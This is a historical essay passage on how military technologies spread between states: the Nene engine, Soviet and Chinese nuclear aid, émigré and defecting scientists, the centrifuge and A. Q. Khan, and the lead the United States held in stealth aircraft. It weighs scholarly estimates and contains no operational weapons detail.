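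Soviet designers were working on a new fighter, the MiG-15, but had no suitable engine for it. The RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* says a prototype was flying within eight months of the Nene's arrival, though it wrongly describes the engine as a gift. Soviet-built copies of the engine were powering the first MiG-15s about 18 months after the first shipment, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*. The fighter had reached Soviet squadrons by October 1949. A year later it shocked American pilots over Korea because it could climb faster and fly higher than any Allied jet.

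The later Conservative government told Parliament that Britain had led the Soviet Union in jet engines by about five years in 1946, and that the sale had cut the lead by about two. The Conservatives had a partisan reason to make Labour's decision look bad, but two years is a moderate claim. Soviet factories were already building jets around copies of captured German engines, so they would have produced a better engine eventually, though it might not have been ready for the Korean War.

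### Soviet help for China

Soviet nuclear aid to China began with civilian projects. From 1955 the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine for experiments on atomic nuclei, and trained Chinese physicists in both countries. Mao Zedong intended from the start to use this aid to build a nuclear weapon, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on interviews and on Chinese and Russian archives.

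The Soviet Union agreed to help China directly with atomic weapons after a crisis in Moscow. In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him, and in early July he sent an envoy to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. When China asked again that month for help with atomic weapons, the Soviet government agreed in principle within weeks, although it had taken more than six months to answer earlier requests. In an agreement of 15 October 1957, it promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles.

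Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was repaying a political debt. An earlier historian, Victor Gobarev, had stressed Khrushchev's faith in world revolution and in China as an ally. The timing better supports Shen and Xia's explanation, but they infer Khrushchev's motive from that timing and quote no document in which he states it.

The Soviet Union gave China extensive help, but with limits. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, though the figure in Russian sources is 640. Soviet lecturers could describe only a 1951 bomb design, each covering his own part, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer one. The Soviet Union supplied equipment for a uranium plant at Lanzhou but withheld the technology for its diffusion barrier, the porous material that separates the two kinds of uranium. The first missiles it sent,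 improved versions of the German V-2, were already out of Soviet service.

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. The two governments then quarreled over an unexploded Sidewinder missile that Chinese engineers had recovered. China took months to hand it over, and it arrived in the Soviet Union wrongly reassembled and without its heat sensor.

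Khrushchev responded by holding back the bomb model. It sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while Soviet officials found fault with the storeroom China had built for it. On 20 June, the Soviet leadership told Beijing in its *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) that delivery might wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests. It added that China would have no fissile material for at least two years, so it did not yet need the design. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, when only nine of thirty promised projects were complete.

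China code-named its first bomb 596, after June 1959, the date of the Soviet letter refusing to deliver a model bomb. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai allowed eight years to build the bomb, and China tested it on 16 October 1964, after little more than five. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage.

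Historians disagree about how much the aid was worth. Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without it, and Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, questions the official Chinese account of "single-handed efforts". The commentary *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the help was narrow and in the long run a hindrance, and rejects Soviet claims to have saved China at least fifteen years. Much of this disagreement disappears if bomb design and fuel production are judged separately. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China's weapons institute began its own work on the bomb in early 1960, after Moscow had refused to hand over the model. The design was therefore mostly Chinese, but the bomb's uranium came from the Lanzhou plant, which Soviet engineers had got well under way. Even so, as Montgomery argues,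 China might have made a plutonium bomb by 1964 without any of this aid.

China tested its bomb four years and two months after the last Soviet specialists left, while Britain took more than six years after the McMahon Act. Britain had people who had helped design a bomb but no plants to make the fuel, whereas China had half-finished plants and newly trained staff. The comparison suggests that a government that wants to cut off a partner should worry about plants at least as much as people, though two cases cannot settle the matter, especially as China gave the work a higher priority.

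### Israel and Pakistan

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built Israel a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium at Dimona, in the Negev desert, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, adds that France handed over a weapon design, and dates the first Israeli weapon to 1967. Both countries regarded Egypt as an enemy. President Gamal Abdel Nasser was backing the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria and led the Arab states opposed to Israel.

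The evidence for Dimona is strong, because a reactor is hard to hide for long. The transfer of the design is harder to check. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so the date of 1967 is an inference. Kroenig's account relies mainly on one history, Avner Cohen's *Israel and the Bomb* (1998).

China helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons because both countries were rivals of India. Kroenig writes that between 1981 and 1986 China supplied highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design, and that Chinese technicians stayed at the enrichment plant until it was working. Pakistan probably assembled its first weapon in 1990 and tested one in 1998. Neither government has published its records, and much of the story comes from American officials and journalists. But there is some physical evidence. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it surrendered bomb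 documents bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and some of them were in Chinese.

### When states give nuclear help, and whether it works

*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010), by the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig, tries to explain in general why governments share nuclear technology. It starts from the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states most. A country able to invade another loses the option of invading, or threatening to, once the other has a bomb. It may also be drawn into regional crises, and its allies may need its protection less. A country too weak to invade loses little, and may gain if the new bomb restrains a stronger enemy.

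In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) predicts that a state is more likely to give nuclear help if it could not invade the recipient, if the two share an enemy, and if it does not depend on a superpower for its own security. He tested these predictions on a new set of data on transfers of plants, fissile material and weapon designs. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for the common view that states sell this help because they need the money.

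French aid to Israel fits all three of Kroenig's predictions. Soviet aid to China fits less well, because the Soviet Union was a superpower with an army on China's border. Kroenig says that Moscow wanted to strengthen China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. But Khrushchev had promised China the bomb ten months before the crisis, and the crisis helped turn him against the promise. The theory also covers only nuclear transfers, so it does not apply to the Nene jet engine, which Britain sold for commercial reasons to the Soviet Union, a state it would soon regard as its main enemy.

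Kroenig also tested whether the help makes a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, during which nine acquired them and twelve received what he calls sensitive assistance. His hazard model estimates how a country's circumstances change its chance of getting the bomb in a given year, if it has not already done so. The coefficient for assistance was 2.093, so a recipient's chance was about 8.1 times (*e* to the power 2.093) that of a similar country without help. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.3 to 28 times.

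The range is this wide because there are so few cases. Only three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, and Kroenig reports in a footnote that the effect stops being statistically significant if he removes any two of them. North Korea, a fourth recipient, tested a bomb in 2006. His classification of Egypt is also inconsistent. The text presents Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it, but his list of recipients includes it, with French assistance in 1980.

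Another problem is that countries that want a bomb are the ones that ask for help, so the help may not be the reason they get one. When Kroenig compared each recipient with the most similar country that had received no help, the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But he matched countries on factors such as wealth, industry and alliances, which don't directly measure how much a government wanted the weapon. A better test is his comparison among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, where assistance raised the chance of getting a bomb by 338 per cent, less than half his main estimate.

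Montgomery replies in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that at least fourteen sensitive transfers took place between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. Designs that suit the supplier's factories may not suit the recipient's, and the countries that ask for help are often the least able to use it. Kroenig answers that suppliers can send technicians as well as drawings, as China did in Pakistan. This may explain part of the difference in results, but it is no guarantee. Soviet technicians left Lanzhou before the plant was finished, and China got it running without them.

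The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studies civilian aid, which Kroenig leaves out of his main measure. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, Fuhrmann argues that states offer this help for strategic reasons too: to strengthen allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009) he also argues that civilian cooperation makes recipients more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, because it trains people and builds facilities that a weapons programme can use.

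In Kroenig's data, by contrast, countries that had foreign help with a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that many had accepted the reactor in return for giving up the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty opened for signature only in 1968, so it could not have restrained the earliest recipients. China was one of them, and its history supports Fuhrmann. Kroenig dates Soviet assistance to China from 1958, but the Soviet Union had been training Chinese nuclear scientists since at least 1956.

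## Scientists who fled, were expelled or changed sides

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins followed several laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, invented at a Canadian defence laboratory. The design was in the scientific journals, but Collins found that nobody got the laser working from published papers alone (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Every team that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one, and even those people could not always say which details mattered.

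Scientists who move take this tacit knowledge with them. They also remember what failed, can answer questions that the documents don't cover, and can train others. This is why states try to recruit them, and why China's chip industry has hired former engineers from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they know only the parts of a project they worked on. Britain's Los Alamos veterans, for example, knew too little about building reactors.

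### The German dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after Hitler took power, the German government ordered the dismissal of civil servants, including professors, who were of Jewish descent or whom it considered politically unreliable. In *Persecution and Escape* (2024), Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues identified 1,370 academics with at least one Jewish grandparent who lost their posts. By January 1945, 81 per cent of those they could trace had emigrated. The United States had taken 473 and Britain 246.

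Germany lost many of its best physicists. The 15 per cent of physicists whom the universities dismissed had received 64 per cent of all citations to German physics, according to Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018). Of 126 displaced physicists whose first refuge the article traced, 36 went to Britain and 30 to the United States.

The refugees tended to follow colleagues who had left earlier. Becker et al. found that academics with ten more former colleagues among the early emigrants were five percentage points more likely to have left by 1939. They also tended to go to the same countries as those colleagues, so a country that took in a few scientists early was likely to attract more.

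### The refugees and the bomb

Two of these refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, started the British atomic bomb programme. They were working at Birmingham University, where other physicists were developing the magnetron for radar. That secret work was closed to refugees from enemy countries, so Frisch and Peierls had time to think about uranium. Early in 1940 they wrote the first technical account of an atomic bomb to reach senior officials in any Allied government (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, which made building one look easier than it was. Britain set up a committee to study the idea and barred both men from joining because they were refugees, although the committee did consult them.

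The committee's findings, the Maud Report, reached Washington in 1941, but the official in charge of American uranium research filed them away without showing them to his scientists. Marcus Oliphant, the head of the Birmingham department, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He explained the results to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and both pressed for a full programme. Ord credits this with bringing about the American commitment. American physicists had also spent two years considering a type of uranium bomb before the British pointed out that it would fizzle.

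Refugees then filled many of the senior posts in the Manhattan Project. Bethe was a refugee, and so was Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy with his Jewish wife and went on to build the first reactor. The spy Klaus Fuchs was also a refugee.

It is harder to say how much later the bomb would have come without the refugees. The basic physics would probably have come almost as soon. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, but once news of fission spread in January 1939, three other physicists saw the possibility within about a week, according to Ord. The refugees probably made more difference by convincing governments that a bomb was practical and that Germany might build one first. If the Americans had begun in earnest even a year later, they probably would not have had a bomb before the war ended.

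The expulsions only partly explain Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg both stayed, and the German army had a uranium project by spring 1939. But Germany never gave the work anything like the industrial resources that the United States did.

### Measuring the gain and the loss

The Nazi government chose which scientists to dismiss largely by ancestry rather than by the quality of their research, so economists have used the dismissals to measure what a country gains or loses when scientists move. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemistry, where patents are a fairly good measure of invention. The Nazis dismissed 93 chemists from German and Austrian universities, and 26 of them came to work in the United States. They compared 60 fields in which these émigrés held American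 patents with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patents by American inventors, not counting the émigrés, rose by 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, Moser and colleagues also classified the fields by what the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning for an American career. This raised the estimate to 71 per cent, which they take as a sign that prejudice had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields.

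Both figures are uncertain. When the study allowed for each field's earlier trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant, although the effects together still were. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held any American patents, a small group to credit with so much growth. Some of that growth may be due to younger refugee chemists, who worked in similar fields.

The results suggest that the émigrés mattered mainly as teachers and collaborators. American chemists already in a field became no more productive after the émigrés arrived. The growth came from new inventors entering the field, and it was slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. A country that takes in scientists may therefore wait decades for the full benefit, unless a war gives it a reason to put them all on one project.

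*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the German loss from the dismissals with the loss from Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ), and the damage lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Waldinger's related work attributes the lasting decline to weaker replacements, since the colleagues who stayed were no less productive than before.

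This seems to conflict with the British and Chinese bomb programmes, where industrial plants mattered at least as much as people. But a plutonium industry takes years to create, while a university can rebuild a laboratory fairly quickly.

### Germans in the Soviet atomic project

In the spring of 1945 close to forty Soviet atomic scientists, some dressed as secret-police colonels, went to Germany to look for laboratories, uranium and people. Oleynikov (2000) points out in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* that the only Soviet atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so its research must almost have stopped for two months. Some Germans went to the Soviet Union willingly, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, who thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on uranium metal, had less choice. Two of the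 disguised scientists invited him to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and he was not free again for ten years.

The Soviet Union used these specialists but kept them away from its most secret work. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) says that the secret police recruited about 400 scientists and technicians and gave them isolated parts of the research. Soviet teams worked on the same problems in parallel. They received the Germans' results but seldom shared their own.

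Some of the Germans wanted to avoid working on the bomb itself. When Beria told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne that his new institute must build it, von Ardenne realised that anyone who did so would never be allowed home, so he offered to work on separating uranium isotopes instead.

Riehl's group probably contributed most to the first Soviet bomb. It set up uranium metal production at a plant outside Moscow, using equipment stripped from German factories. By mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of pure metal a month. The CIA estimated that the Germans had brought production forward by six to twelve months. The Soviet reactors needed this metal to make plutonium, so getting it earlier may well have brought the first test forward.

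German ore, which Kurchatov credited with saving a year, was at least as important. Soviet searchers found about 300 tons of uranium compounds in all, enough, Oleynikov calculates, to fuel both the first experimental reactor and the first plutonium-producing one. Kurchatov's estimate of a year and the CIA's of six to twelve months overlap, because without German help the shortages of ore and metal would have delayed the same reactors at the same time. A combined saving of about a year seems reasonable, close to the lower estimates of what the spies saved.

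The other German groups did less for the first bomb. Several worked on uranium separation, which a plutonium bomb did not need. A group under the chemist Max Vollmer worked on producing heavy water, which some reactors use. Oleynikov, who had access to Soviet records, found that the group's plant was inefficient and had no immediate use in the bomb programme. The CIA thought the group had probably made a significant contribution to heavy-water production, but American intelligence relied partly on returned Germans, who often did not know what had become of their work.

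The Soviet Union took the Germans off secret work for about two and a half years before letting them leave. Most returned in 1955. By then Britain and the United States had a joint programme, Dragon, that tracked which Germans were in the Soviet nuclear project and when they would return. One of its targets, according to the National Security Archive, was the physicist Heinz Barwich, who defected to the West in 1964.

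### The V-2 engineers

Germany successfully flew the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, for the first time in October 1942. In 1945 the United States got most of the programme's best people and material, including its technical director Wernher von Braun, more than 100 of his engineers, and parts for about 100 missiles. Over the following years Operation Paperclip brought some 1,600 German specialists of all kinds to the United States.

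The Soviet Union got mostly less senior staff. The best known was Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance expert. He and hundreds of other Germans redrew the V-2's plans and restarted production in the Soviet zone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. In May 1946 Stalin secretly decided to move the work to Russia. Before dawn one day that October, soldiers surrounded the Germans' homes and took the specialists and their families to waiting trains.

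The Soviet copy of the V-2 first flew successfully in October 1948, six years after the original. By then the Soviet Union was moving Gröttrup's group to an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. The Germans designed more advanced missiles there, but Soviet factories built none of them, and the group went home in the early 1950s. Soviet memoirs barely mention the Germans, and the most-cited one claims that Soviet engineers had mastered the basics by 1947, according to War on the Rocks. The writers had reason to play down foreign help. Still, Soviet engineers had clearly learned to manage without the Germans, who had been gone for several years when the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957.

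The Americans gave their Germans far more responsibility. Von Braun's team ran the army's missile development in Alabama, built the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958, and later developed the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. But the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, came from a separate air force programme, and it did not fly its full range until November 1958, fifteen months after its Soviet counterpart. The United States had the better German team, but the Soviet Union had made long-range missiles a higher priority, partly because it had no bomber bases near the United States.

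### Qian Xuesen

The United States also drove out one of its own rocket scientists. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935 to study, became a professor at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany as a temporary colonel, where he questioned von Braun. In June 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian denied it, but the authorities withdrew his security clearance.

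He then decided to go to China, and the government stopped him. It held him for two weeks and ordered him deported, but also forbade him to leave because he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance, mostly confined to the Los Angeles area. In 1955, during talks with China over citizens each country was holding, the United States let him go, and he sailed in September. His biographer Iris Chang, in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no good evidence that he had been a spy.

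In October 1956 Qian became head of China's first missile research institute. China flew a copy of a Soviet missile in November 1960 and a longer-range missile of its own in June 1964. In October 1966 it fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. It launched its first satellite in April 1970.

Qian was one of several contributors to China's missile program, although both Chinese publicity and American regret have encouraged people to give him all the credit. The first Chinese missile came from the Soviet Union, which supplied samples, drawings and instructors. Qian had lost access to American secrets in 1950, before the United States had developed a large ballistic missile. Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, who became two of China's leading missile designers, had also studied in the United States and gone home in the 1940s.

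Qian probably contributed most to planning and training. He persuaded China's leaders that they could build missiles sooner than modern aircraft, and he taught engineers who had never seen a rocket. The institute flew its copy less than three months after the Soviet specialists left in August 1960, so it had evidently learned enough to finish the work without them. China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps several years later.

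### The gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for separating uranium, passed from the Soviet Union to the West, and from there to Pakistan, largely through two men. It uses far less energy than the Manhattan Project's plants did, but wartime teams in several countries had tried it and given up. In the summer of 1946 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian with a scientific degree, came from a Soviet prison camp to von Ardenne's institute on the Black Sea. He took charge of centrifuge experiments in a group that grew to between 60 and 100 people and had a working machine in the early 1950s.

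The Soviet Union kept Zippe away from its centrifuge project for a time before letting him go in 1956. He discovered at a conference in Amsterdam the next year that Western researchers were well behind the Soviet work. In 1958 he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory in about two years. The Soviet cooling-off period failed because nobody in the West had overtaken the work in the meantime.

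Zippe could carry the centrifuge design in his head because it did not require him to remember much. Ord notes that the improvements that made the centrifuge practical were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and only adjusted the details. The CIA does not seem to have appreciated what the Soviet Union had gained, since its January 1957 summary of German contributions left out the centrifuge.

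In 1960 the United States made centrifuge research secret and persuaded its allies to do the same. Ten years later Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their work in a joint enterprise, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. In 1974, the year India first tested a nuclear device, his employer had him translate secret German documents into Dutch. He wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help, and in December 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copied designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

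By Khan's account, Pakistan first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978, just over two years after he returned. Pakistan needed several more years to make enough for weapons, even with Chinese help. From 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

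Khan's customers did much worse than Pakistan with similar technology. Iran told international inspectors that it first tested centrifuges with uranium in 1999, twelve years after its first purchase. Libya began buying in 1997 and never enriched any uranium. This is consistent with the buyers lacking skills that the drawings did not convey, since Pakistan had Khan himself and his European contacts. But Iran was at war until 1988 and bought its equipment in stages, and Libya had few engineers of any kind, so the lack of those skills probably explains only part of the difference.

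### Defectors from the Soviet bloc

Some people deliberately brought Soviet secrets west. In September 1953, two months after the fighting in Korea ended, the North Korean pilot No Kum-sok landed a MiG-15 at an American base near Seoul. American test pilots could then fly the jet that had surprised American pilots in Korea three years earlier. Its Soviet engine was descended from the British Rolls-Royce Nene.

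Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew his MiG-25 to Hakodate in northern Japan on 6 September 1976. Western analysts had seen that the aircraft was extremely fast and had large wings, and feared it was also agile. American and Japanese specialists took it apart and found a heavy machine, built mostly of steel, with vacuum tubes in its electronics. It was good at chasing bombers in a straight line but turned poorly. Japan returned it in crates that November.

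The United States found little in the MiG-25 that it wanted to copy. It learned more about what its own aircraft would face, but too late to save money on the F-15 fighter, which was already in service. The air force had designed the F-15 partly to beat what it imagined the MiG-25 to be. The Soviet Union had to assume that the West now understood the MiG-25's radar, and fitted a new one at considerable expense.

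Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a secret Soviet biological weapons programme much larger than Western intelligence had believed. The Soviet Union had built it up in violation of a treaty it signed in 1972. Britain and the United States, which had given up such weapons, used his information to press Gorbachev to close the programme.

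## Stealth aircraft: a lead measured in decades

A stealth aircraft returns so little of a radar's signal that defenders detect it late or not at all. The United States had one, the F-117, in service by October 1983. China put its first into service in 2017 and Russia in 2020, so the American lead lasted about 34 years, compared with four years for the atomic bomb. Yet the basic theory was public throughout, and an important part of it came from the Soviet Union.

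### Shrinking the echo

Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because radio waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. A radar's detection range is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section shortens the range by only about a sixth. Brow recounts that most designers in the early 1970s thought such a small gain was not worth much effort.

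Soviet-made air defences had inflicted heavy losses on American aircraft in Vietnam and on Israeli aircraft in the 1973 war. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to cut the range at which Soviet radars could detect an American aircraft by 90%. Westwick (2021) points out in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that this required a radar cross-section ten thousand times smaller.

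Materials that absorb radio waves could weaken an aircraft's radar echo. German designers had tried a layer of carbon, sawdust and glue between sheets of plywood during the Second World War, and the American SR-71 spy plane used absorbent materials in the 1960s. But an aircraft's shape mattered more. A flat metal panel reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a designer can tilt it to send the echo away from the radar. Lockheed built the F-117 almost entirely from flat panels, partly because the computers of the time could calculate the echo from flat surfaces more easily than from curved ones.

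Once the main reflection is directed away from the radar, much of what still reaches it comes from the edges of the panels, which scatter waves in many directions. The standard theory dealt badly with edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to correct it and published his method in 1962. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. Brow says it was central to Lockheed's winning design, while Westwick says that Lockheed's competitor Northrop made particular use of it. Ufimtsev later said that senior Soviet designers took no interest in his method.

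Turning the theory into an aircraft that could fly also required advances in flight control. Stealthy shapes are often unstable in the air, and a pilot cannot react fast enough to control them. The F-117 relied on computers that adjusted its controls continuously, a technology that NASA and the air force had been developing for more than a decade. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, the founder of Lockheed's secret design division, the Skunk Works, thought the F-117 would never fly.

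### From secret prototype to the Gulf War

The programme began with little secrecy because nobody knew whether it would matter. The lack of secrecy helped Lockheed, since DARPA's first contracts had left out the Skunk Works, and its director, Ben Rich, had to ask to join the competition. After Lockheed won the contract for a prototype in April 1976, the Pentagon moved the work to its highest level of secrecy. By then Soviet analysts had known about it for about a year from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

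Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, and the F-117 followed in June 1981. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in 1980 that the United States was working on stealth, but the government did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, five years after it entered service. It kept the aircraft secret even from Britain until late 1985. Northrop won the contract for a larger stealth bomber, the B-2, in 1981.

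Secrecy added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2, according to Westwick. It also helped the engineers. With few auditors or members of Congress to satisfy, Lockheed flew Have Blue 20 months after signing the contract, and the F-117 in 31 months. Leaks did not necessarily help Soviet analysts, because published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. A radar would detect an aircraft with the largest of these cross-sections from about 47 times as far away as one with the smallest.

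The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in 1989, but Iraq was a better test because Panama had hardly any air defences to evade. On the first night of the Gulf War in January 1991, F-117s bombed Baghdad without first having to destroy the radars and missiles around it. They flew only 2 per cent of the coalition's attack missions in the war but struck nearly 40 per cent of the strategic targets, and Iraq shot none of them down. After this demonstration, China and Russia began to rethink how they would fight an air war.

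### What leaked

The FBI stopped at least one leak during the Cold War. In December 1984 it arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who had offered stealth documents to men he took for Soviet agents. The best-known later losses were mainly to China.

On 27 March 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian missile unit shot down an F-117 near Belgrade. The Americans had been sending F-117s along the same routes for days. The Serbs also used an old radar whose waves were metres long, and a stealth aircraft's shape hides it less well from waves about as long as parts of the aircraft. Belgrade's aviation museum displays pieces of the F-117. In January 2011, Croatia's former military chief told the Associated Press that Chinese agents had travelled around the area buying other pieces from farmers.

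Andrea and Mauro Gilli, specialists in military technology, state as fact in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that China obtained the wreck of the F-117. They add in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that Russia examined it too. Neither government has published what it learned. The coatings and internal structure would have been the most useful parts, since anyone could see the shape in photographs. But the design was already about twenty years old. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, has curved surfaces, so its designers did not copy the F-117's shape.

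Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had helped design the B-2's propulsion system at Northrop, sold his expertise to China between 2003 and 2005 for at least $110,000. He designed an exhaust nozzle that would make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to find. An American court convicted him in 2010, and he was sentenced to 32 years in prison. The trial did not show that he had contributed to a stealth aircraft, although the nozzle's design principles would be useful for one.

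Between 2008 and 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, helped two hackers in China choose targets and translate what they stole from American defence companies. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was sentenced to just under four years in prison. The hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft, and they also stole material on the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters. In one report, they boasted that the F-35 material would help China catch up quickly with the United States. They may have exaggerated, since they had reason to impress their customers, as did the Soviet officials who reported savings from stolen technology.

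The largest theft was probably from the Pentagon. Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers entered its servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs. But the J-20 first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled its basic shape before they received many of these files. Stolen data could still have helped with electronics and later versions. The Washington Times (2019) reported that photographs of a new J-20 appeared to show copies of two American fighter technologies. Photographs cannot show whether the copies worked as well as the originals or whether they came from theft.

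### When the rivals caught up

Despite its name, the F-117 "stealth fighter" was a small bomber. The F-22, which entered service in December 2005, was the first stealth aircraft able to fight other aircraft. It is the closest American counterpart to China's J-20 and Russia's Su-57. The table gives the lag behind both the F-117 and the F-22.

| Aircraft | First flight | Entry into service | Lag behind the F-117 (first flight / service) | Lag behind the F-22 (first flight / service) |
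|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | June 1981 | October 1983 | | |
| F-22 | September 1997 | December 2005 | | |
| J-20 | January 2011 | Autumn 2017 | 30 / 34 years | 13 / 12 years |
| Su-57 | January 2010 | December 2020 | 29 / 37 years | 12 / 15 years |

The J-20's lag is therefore 34 years if the milestone is any stealth aircraft, or 12 if it is a stealth fighter comparable to the F-22. In The Diplomat, the Gillis date the F-117's entry into service to 1987, which would cut the longer lag to 30 years. The Su-57 first flew a year before the J-20 but entered service three years after it, and Russia has built far fewer Su-57s than China has built J-20s.

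China then expanded its J-20 fleet quickly. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) reports that about 500 were in service in December 2026, whereas the United States built only 187 F-22s. That comparison overstates China's position, because the United States has also bought hundreds of F-35s. But *China Diperkirakan Punya Lebih 500 Jet Siluman J-20, Lampaui Armada F-35A AS* (Republika, 2026), published in July, reported that the J-20 fleet was larger than even the American fleet of F-35As, the air force version.

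China has also launched a second stealth fighter, the J-35, by catapult from the aircraft carrier Fujian. Only the United States had previously launched a stealth fighter that way. Two larger advances became public in December 2024, when people in China photographed new tailless stealth aircraft that Western analysts call the J-36 and the J-XDS. In *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (Altman, 2026), Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary until January 2025, said he thought American technology was generally more sophisticated, but he said of the Chinese aircraft, "They may not be quite as good as us, but I don't know."

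Brow dates the end of the American advantage to 2002, fifteen years before the J-20 entered service. He based that date on the appearance of countermeasures, which makes sense if the purpose of stealth was to bomb a great power. China and Russia could counter stealth aircraft even without detecting them, by threatening the air bases and carriers they flew from. Against weaker countries the advantage lasted much longer, as Brow expected. In June 2025 seven B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites and all returned safely. The J-20's entry into service in 2017 is a better date for tracing the spread of the technology itself.

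### The argument that copying has become harder

Scholars of international politics have often assumed that latecomers have an advantage, because they can copy what works and avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that this advantage has shrunk. It depends on whether the copier can use foreign designs without first building a new industry, and whether the necessary knowledge moves easily between countries. They think the growing complexity of weapons has made both much less likely.

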